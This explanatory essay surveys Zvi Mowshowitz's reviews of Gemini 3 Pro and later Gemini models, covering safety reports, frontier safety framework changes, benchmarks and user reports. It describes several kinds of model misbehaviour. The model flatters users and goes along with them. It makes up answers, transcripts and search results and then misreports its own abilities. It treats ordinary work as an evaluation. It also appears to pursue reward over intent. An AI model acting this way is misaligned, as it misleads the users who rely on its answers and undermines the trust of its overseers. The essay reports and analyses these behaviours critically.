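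For a second opinion on safety, Zvi quoted Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Hendrycks wrote that Gemini was worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on jailbreaks, bioweapons assistance, overconfidence, deception and harmful actions. The Center for AI Safety ranked Gemini 3 Pro ninth on its Risk Index, which averages six tests of such behaviour, and first for capability with both text and images. Claude Opus 4.5, released a week after Gemini, had the best risk score, at 33.6 out of 100 (lower is safer). The ranking supports Zvi's view that Gemini is relatively unsafe in practice, but it isn't independent of the Hendrycks quotation, since both come from the same organisation.

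*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives a different picture of disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions, and the average was about 41. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all in the middle group. Since 2024, Google had lost 6 points, Anthropic 5 and OpenAI 14, and OpenAI ranked below Google.

This doesn't refute Zvi, because most of the questions aren't about safety tests. Twenty are about training data, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google five points on those. The scores also predate Gemini 3. But they suggest that OpenAI's advantage over Google was limited to certain kinds of disclosure.

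### What Google changed in 2026

Google's safety reporting got worse with its next major release, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. Google ran the full set of tests, but *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives only a summary table and refers readers to the Gemini 3 report for details. The new model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 matches a human reference solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its highest odds ratio for manipulation was 3.6, the same as its predecessor's, and Google again gave no baseline.

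In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi called the summary "way better than nothing" but "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be the most capable available. He was harsher about an upgrade to Deep Think, which Google had released shortly before with no safety results. Google said its framework didn't strictly require new tests, but that it had run some and would share them soon.

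Google updated the framework on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant" rather than "severe" harm and require Google to assess the risk and respond in proportion. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a model could now require action even if it fell short of the threshold Google revised in 2025. Another is called Stealth and Situational Awareness, close to the name Zvi had asked for, although the framework now groups it under AI research and misalignment.

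The update did less to address outside scrutiny. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomed the new levels but criticised the framework for relying on Google's own judgment. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but doesn't say when it would do so or what they could see.

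## Gemini 3 Pro in use, and Google's place at the end of 2025

Zvi's first post on Gemini 3 Pro covered its safety documents. His second, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, came out on 24 November, six days after the model's release, and described what it was like to use.

The title quotes the model's description of itself. A user named Wyatt had asked it about consciousness, then told it to look up papers on whether language models can introspect. When he suggested that it was being sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them against the evidence, it agreed with that too and called itself "a vast intelligence with no spine". In the same conversation, it went from denying that it was conscious to claiming that it was, and that Google had tortured it in training.

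Zvi adopted the line as his verdict, but he pointed out that a model with no spine would tell Wyatt whatever it expected him to want to hear, so nobody could trust the rest of the conversation. The line itself is no more trustworthy, because Wyatt had more or less asked for it. The real evidence for Zvi's verdict is in other parts of the review.

### Recommendations and scores

Zvi recommended Gemini 3 Pro to anyone who wanted raw intelligence, the best chance of a right answer, or a teacher for an established subject. He also called it "definitely your pick" for creative writing and humour, a big change from March, when he had counted Gemini among the "Fun Police". He found that opinions on its coding differed wildly, and he told anyone doing serious work to try at least the big three. He thought people who wanted a friend should use something else. Gemini skipped the pleasantries, and he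 had to wade through bullet points and charts to find what he wanted.

He had many scores to support the first part. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 percent. A preview of its Deep Think mode reached 45.1 percent at a hundred times the cost. The results below are all percentages, and most come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of new models.

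| Benchmark | Subject | Gemini 3 Pro | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 37 | 26 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 56 | 46 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Competitive programming | 49 | 45 (GPT-5) |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 96 | 99 (GPT-5.1) |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 70 | 74 (GPT-5.1) |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 71 | 75 (GPT-5.1) |
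| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | Customer service with software tools | 87 | 93 (Grok 4.1, Kimi K2 Thinking) |

Gemini also took a clear lead on WeirdML, scoring 69.9 percent, with the best result so far on 7 of the 17 tasks. It had topped the test in March too. Håvard Ihle, who runs the test, noticed that Gemini was barely ahead of GPT-5.1 after one attempt but almost ten points ahead after five, because it made better use of the results of its earlier tries.

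Gemini 3 Pro's weakest result among the prominent benchmarks was on SWE-bench, which tests software repair. Zvi thought OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex-Max was plausibly ahead there, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson took the result as a good sign for Anthropic, whose business depends on coding.

Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had early access, liked the model but urged caution about public benchmarks. He wrote that companies are under pressure to train on material that resembles the tests, and that the best defence is to talk to the models yourself. Google's method of filtering its training data raised a specific concern. Test makers put a "canary string" in their documents so that developers can find and exclude them, but Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company searched for the contents of the tests instead. Zvi would have filtered for both. He still believed the scores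 were real, and private tests like Ihle's give him some support.

### The argument about training

Zvi worried about the trade-offs Google had made to get those scores. Training rewards a model for hitting targets, and he thought it had made Gemini 3 Pro pursue them unusually hard. Given a request, the model tends to infer what people in similar situations usually ask and what answer they would want, then gives that answer.

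This often works very well, which would explain the benchmarks. But it can fail when the user has asked a slightly different question or the expected answer is false. The model also tends to leave out details that don't fit, because a clean story looks more like a good answer. One user, Conrad Barski, compared it to a public relations director who keeps every reply "on message". If the model has no answer, it tends to make one up.

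The mechanism is plausible. If a task gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model scores better by guessing than by admitting ignorance. But Zvi was inferring how the model was trained from how it behaved. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited the model's progress to better pre-training and post-training, but gave no details that would confirm or rule out this explanation. Google may also have done nothing unusual to encourage guessing, and put less work than Anthropic into teaching its model to decline.

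Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3 Pro's guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored +13, against a previous best of +2, and answered 53 percent of the questions correctly, against a previous best of 39 percent.

The same test also measures how often a model hallucinates, which means making up a false statement and presenting it as fact. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Gemini's rate was 88 percent. It failed to get 47 percent of the questions right, so it gave false answers to about 41 percent of all questions (88 percent of 47). Subtracting 41 from the 53 percent it got right gives +12, and rounding can account for the missing point.

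The table shows what would happen to Gemini's score if it kept its knowledge but declined as readily as its rivals.

| Hallucination rate | Model with that rate | Wrong answers | Net score with Gemini's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | +12 |
| 51% | GPT-5.1 High | 24% | +29 |
| 48% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 23% | +30 |
| 26% | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12% | +41 |

The last column is a little generous, since a model that declined more often would also withhold some correct guesses. Still, Google gave up a lot of reliability that its rivals had shown to be possible.

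Gemini nonetheless ranked first on a test that penalises false answers, so whether Zvi's complaint outweighs the model's knowledge depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a false answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good, Gemini's score on these questions falls below zero, and the user would do better with a model that never answered. Someone who can check a reply in seconds may not mind false answers, but Zvi wanted to be able to trust results and would rather a model missed something than invented it.

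### Tests and complaints from users

Elicit, which makes AI tools for reviewing scientific papers, ran its own tests of Gemini on questions about papers. Gemini got about 95 percent right, against 90 percent for Elicit's internal baseline. But 6 percent of the time it wrongly reported that the paper didn't contain the answer, which Elicit's own model never did. This is a different mistake from the one Zvi emphasised.

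Elicit's other finding fits Mowshowitz's account better. When writing reports, Gemini often left things out to produce "an overarching narrative". Asked about hydrocortisone for septic shock, where two major trials contradict each other, it mentioned both trials without explaining why they differed. Elicit's model discussed the contradiction in depth. Elicit was comparing Gemini with a system it had built for this work, and it acknowledged that careful prompting might fix all of these problems, though it noted that many people use models without special prompting.

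The rest of the evidence on hallucination is anecdotal. One user found that Gemini had invented search results instead of running a search. Another said it had made up a product line for his company, and a third got fictitious legal cases. Ed Hendel asked for a transcript of an audio file and received a fake conversation. When he challenged it, the model replied that it couldn't read audio files. That may also have been untrue, because Willison had tried Gemini 3 Pro on audio transcription the day it came out. However, Hendel's app may not have passed the file to the model.

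Reports like these can't establish how often the model hallucinates, but comparing them across models is more informative than any single report. Zvi hadn't seen hallucination complaints this common in his threads on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Several users went further and called the model a liar, or deceptive and hostile. But in AI Diplomacy, a contest in which models play a board game of alliances and betrayal, Gemini 3 Pro won with a betrayal rate of 11 percent, compared with 100 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The invented transcripts therefore didn't come from a tendency to deceive in every setting.

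### Doubts about the date, and about being tested

In the oddest reports, the model disputed the date. Karpathy told it that it was 2025, and it replied that he must be tricking it. He gave it articles and pictures as proof, and it dismissed them as AI-generated, pointing out supposed giveaways in the thumbnails. He then realised that web search was off, and once he turned it on, the model found that he was right. He thought he might have been using an early version with out-of-date instructions.

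Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter on AI, asked the final version of Gemini 3 Pro to edit a piece of nonfiction. Its instructions gave the correct date, but the summary of its reasoning showed it treating November 2025 as an imagined future and GPT-5 as a model that didn't exist. It returned the edits with no hint of this. Another user said that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of his coding sessions, sometimes even after a web search.

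This is partly because a model's training data ends months before its release, so today's date is always later than anything in that data. But that doesn't explain why the model would reject search results as fakes.

Blair also found that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99 percent. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10 and 65 percent. These figures may be unreliable, because a model that tells people what they seem to expect may well say yes when someone asks whether it is being tested. The reasoning summaries are better evidence, since nobody had raised the subject.

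Blair guessed that Google had trained the model so heavily on evaluations that it came to treat everything as a test, and that nobody fixed this because it raised the scores. Zvi thought this "evaluation paranoia" was bad in itself and a plausible cause of some of the hallucinations. Both explanations are conjecture, since Google's safety report had confirmed only that the model sometimes recognised a real test, not that it mistook ordinary work for one.

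### The users who liked it

Zvi also quoted a lot of praise, some of which contradicts his title. Nathan Labenz, the podcast host, used a preview of the model while trying to understand his son's cancer diagnosis and treatment. He called it brilliant and "not afraid to tell you when you're wrong", though he still checked difficult reasoning against GPT-5 Pro. Gemini was the first model to pass another user's private test, which was built around long lists of dated facts and gave models many chances to hallucinate. A third user asked three models to cross-reference dozens of pages of an obscure video game wiki. Claude timed out, ChatGPT made things up, and Gemini gave the right answer within seconds.

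Other users liked Gemini's manner. One was about to cancel his ChatGPT subscription because Gemini had "No sass" and didn't act like his buddy. Several found it funny, and Zvi agreed. He was sad to report that it wrote an above-average essay on walruses and anti-capitalism in the style of the blogger Scott Alexander.

Every's *Vibe Check* (2025) described Gemini 3 Pro as fast, reliable and surprisingly funny, but said it could overreach and wasn't yet a top writer. Zvi found this weird because the other reports praised the model's writing and considered reliability its weakness. He suggested that Gemini might be dependable on familiar tasks and erratic on unfamiliar ones. This would reconcile most of the reports in the thread, but it's hard to test without an independent way to tell which tasks are familiar.

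Google's staff described the model in terms nearly opposite to Zvi's. Anca Dragan, who co-leads post-training with a focus on safety and alignment, said she most liked that it told her what she needed to hear "instead of just cheering me on". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it by far his favourite model for style and depth, and had used it to rebuild a testbed of *Theme Park*, a game he programmed in the 1990s, within hours.

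They had an obvious interest in the launch, but Labenz didn't, and he said much the same as Dragan. Zvi hadn't noticed flattery when he asked questions, which he attributed to having learned to phrase them very neutrally. Another user reported that Gemini had called his hobbyist code "world class". The disagreement may come partly from what people asked, since a medical question with scans and test results behind it leaves less room for flattery than a chat about consciousness.

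### Where Zvi ranked Google

Zvi ended the review with Gemini 3 Pro as his default, or "daily driver", at least for technical work outside coding. For most purposes he would have preferred to stay with Claude or even ChatGPT, because he had to treat Gemini with so much suspicion and its prose was wordy. He found Claude Sonnet 4.5 more pleasant, more trustworthy and, in practice, faster, so he used it whenever he knew it could do the job. He also worried that Gemini wasn't "having a good time" and that he might accidentally torture it.

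Mowshowitz wasn't persuaded to switch to Gemini 3 Pro for coding. He tried Antigravity, the coding tool that Google launched with the model, and ran into compiler errors, though he said his request might have been unfair. He expected the best approach to involve Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, whether or not it also used Gemini.

He was similarly divided about the company. He credited Google with data, customers, capital, talent, its own AI chips and many products to put a model into, and wrote, "By all rights they should win big." But he also called it deeply dysfunctional, extremely averse to legal and reputational risk, and unable to move like a startup. As a small example, he warned readers in the same post that Google made it remarkably difficult to pay for the model.

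Gemini did not stay at the top of Zvi's list for long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the day his review appeared. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) described Opus 4.5 as consequential and wrote that Anthropic's claim that it could track down complicated bugs "held up". The model also scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, more than Gemini 3 Pro in its standard mode.

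By mid-December, Zvi was describing Opus 4.5 as an excellent coder that was less sycophantic than the competition and had much better personality, alignment and prose. He was using Claude Code to build browser extensions. Opus had also overtaken Gemini 3 Pro on Arena, which he found "so weird" because he had long thought that the site's voters underrated Claude. In November he had put up with Gemini because it was the smartest model available, but Opus 4.5 had largely removed that reason.

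OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also released in December, changed less. It led on FrontierScience, OpenAI's own new set of science problems, with 77 percent on the olympiad questions and 25 percent on the research questions. But it came only fifth on Arena's main text ranking, below GPT-5.1, which Zvi thought made sense given its personality. OpenAI's new image model looked about as good to him as Google's Nano Banana Pro, and he planned to send every image request to both.

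Google ended the year with Gemini 3 Flash, which Zvi thought was fast and cheap and had most of Gemini 3 Pro's intelligence. He expected it to find a niche. In the same roundup he repeated his diagnosis of the Gemini models in stronger terms, writing that Gemini wanted to "wirehead", or pursue the reward itself instead of what the reward was meant to encourage.

### His later reviews

Zvi's judgment had barely changed by the time of Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The model scored 77 percent on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in the mid-60s, but Zvi summed up the general reaction as "It's a Gemini model" and almost never used his own Ultra subscription. Sloan (2026), in *Maybe the G in AGI stands for Gemini*, disagreed and named the Gemini models as favourites for their speed, price and versatility, though mainly for use inside larger programs rather than for conversation.

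Zvi was more hopeful about Gemini 4 that autumn. In *AI #192* (2026), he noted that the Carbon version topped a major index, but complained that nobody could use it yet and that "Google fails marketing forever". Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Carbon's successor, Neon, third overall, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zvi called the feedback on Neon "remarkably positive" in *AI #196* (2026) and admitted he hadn't yet given it the coverage it likely deserved. A week later, in *AI #197* (2026), he was still mostly using Claude.
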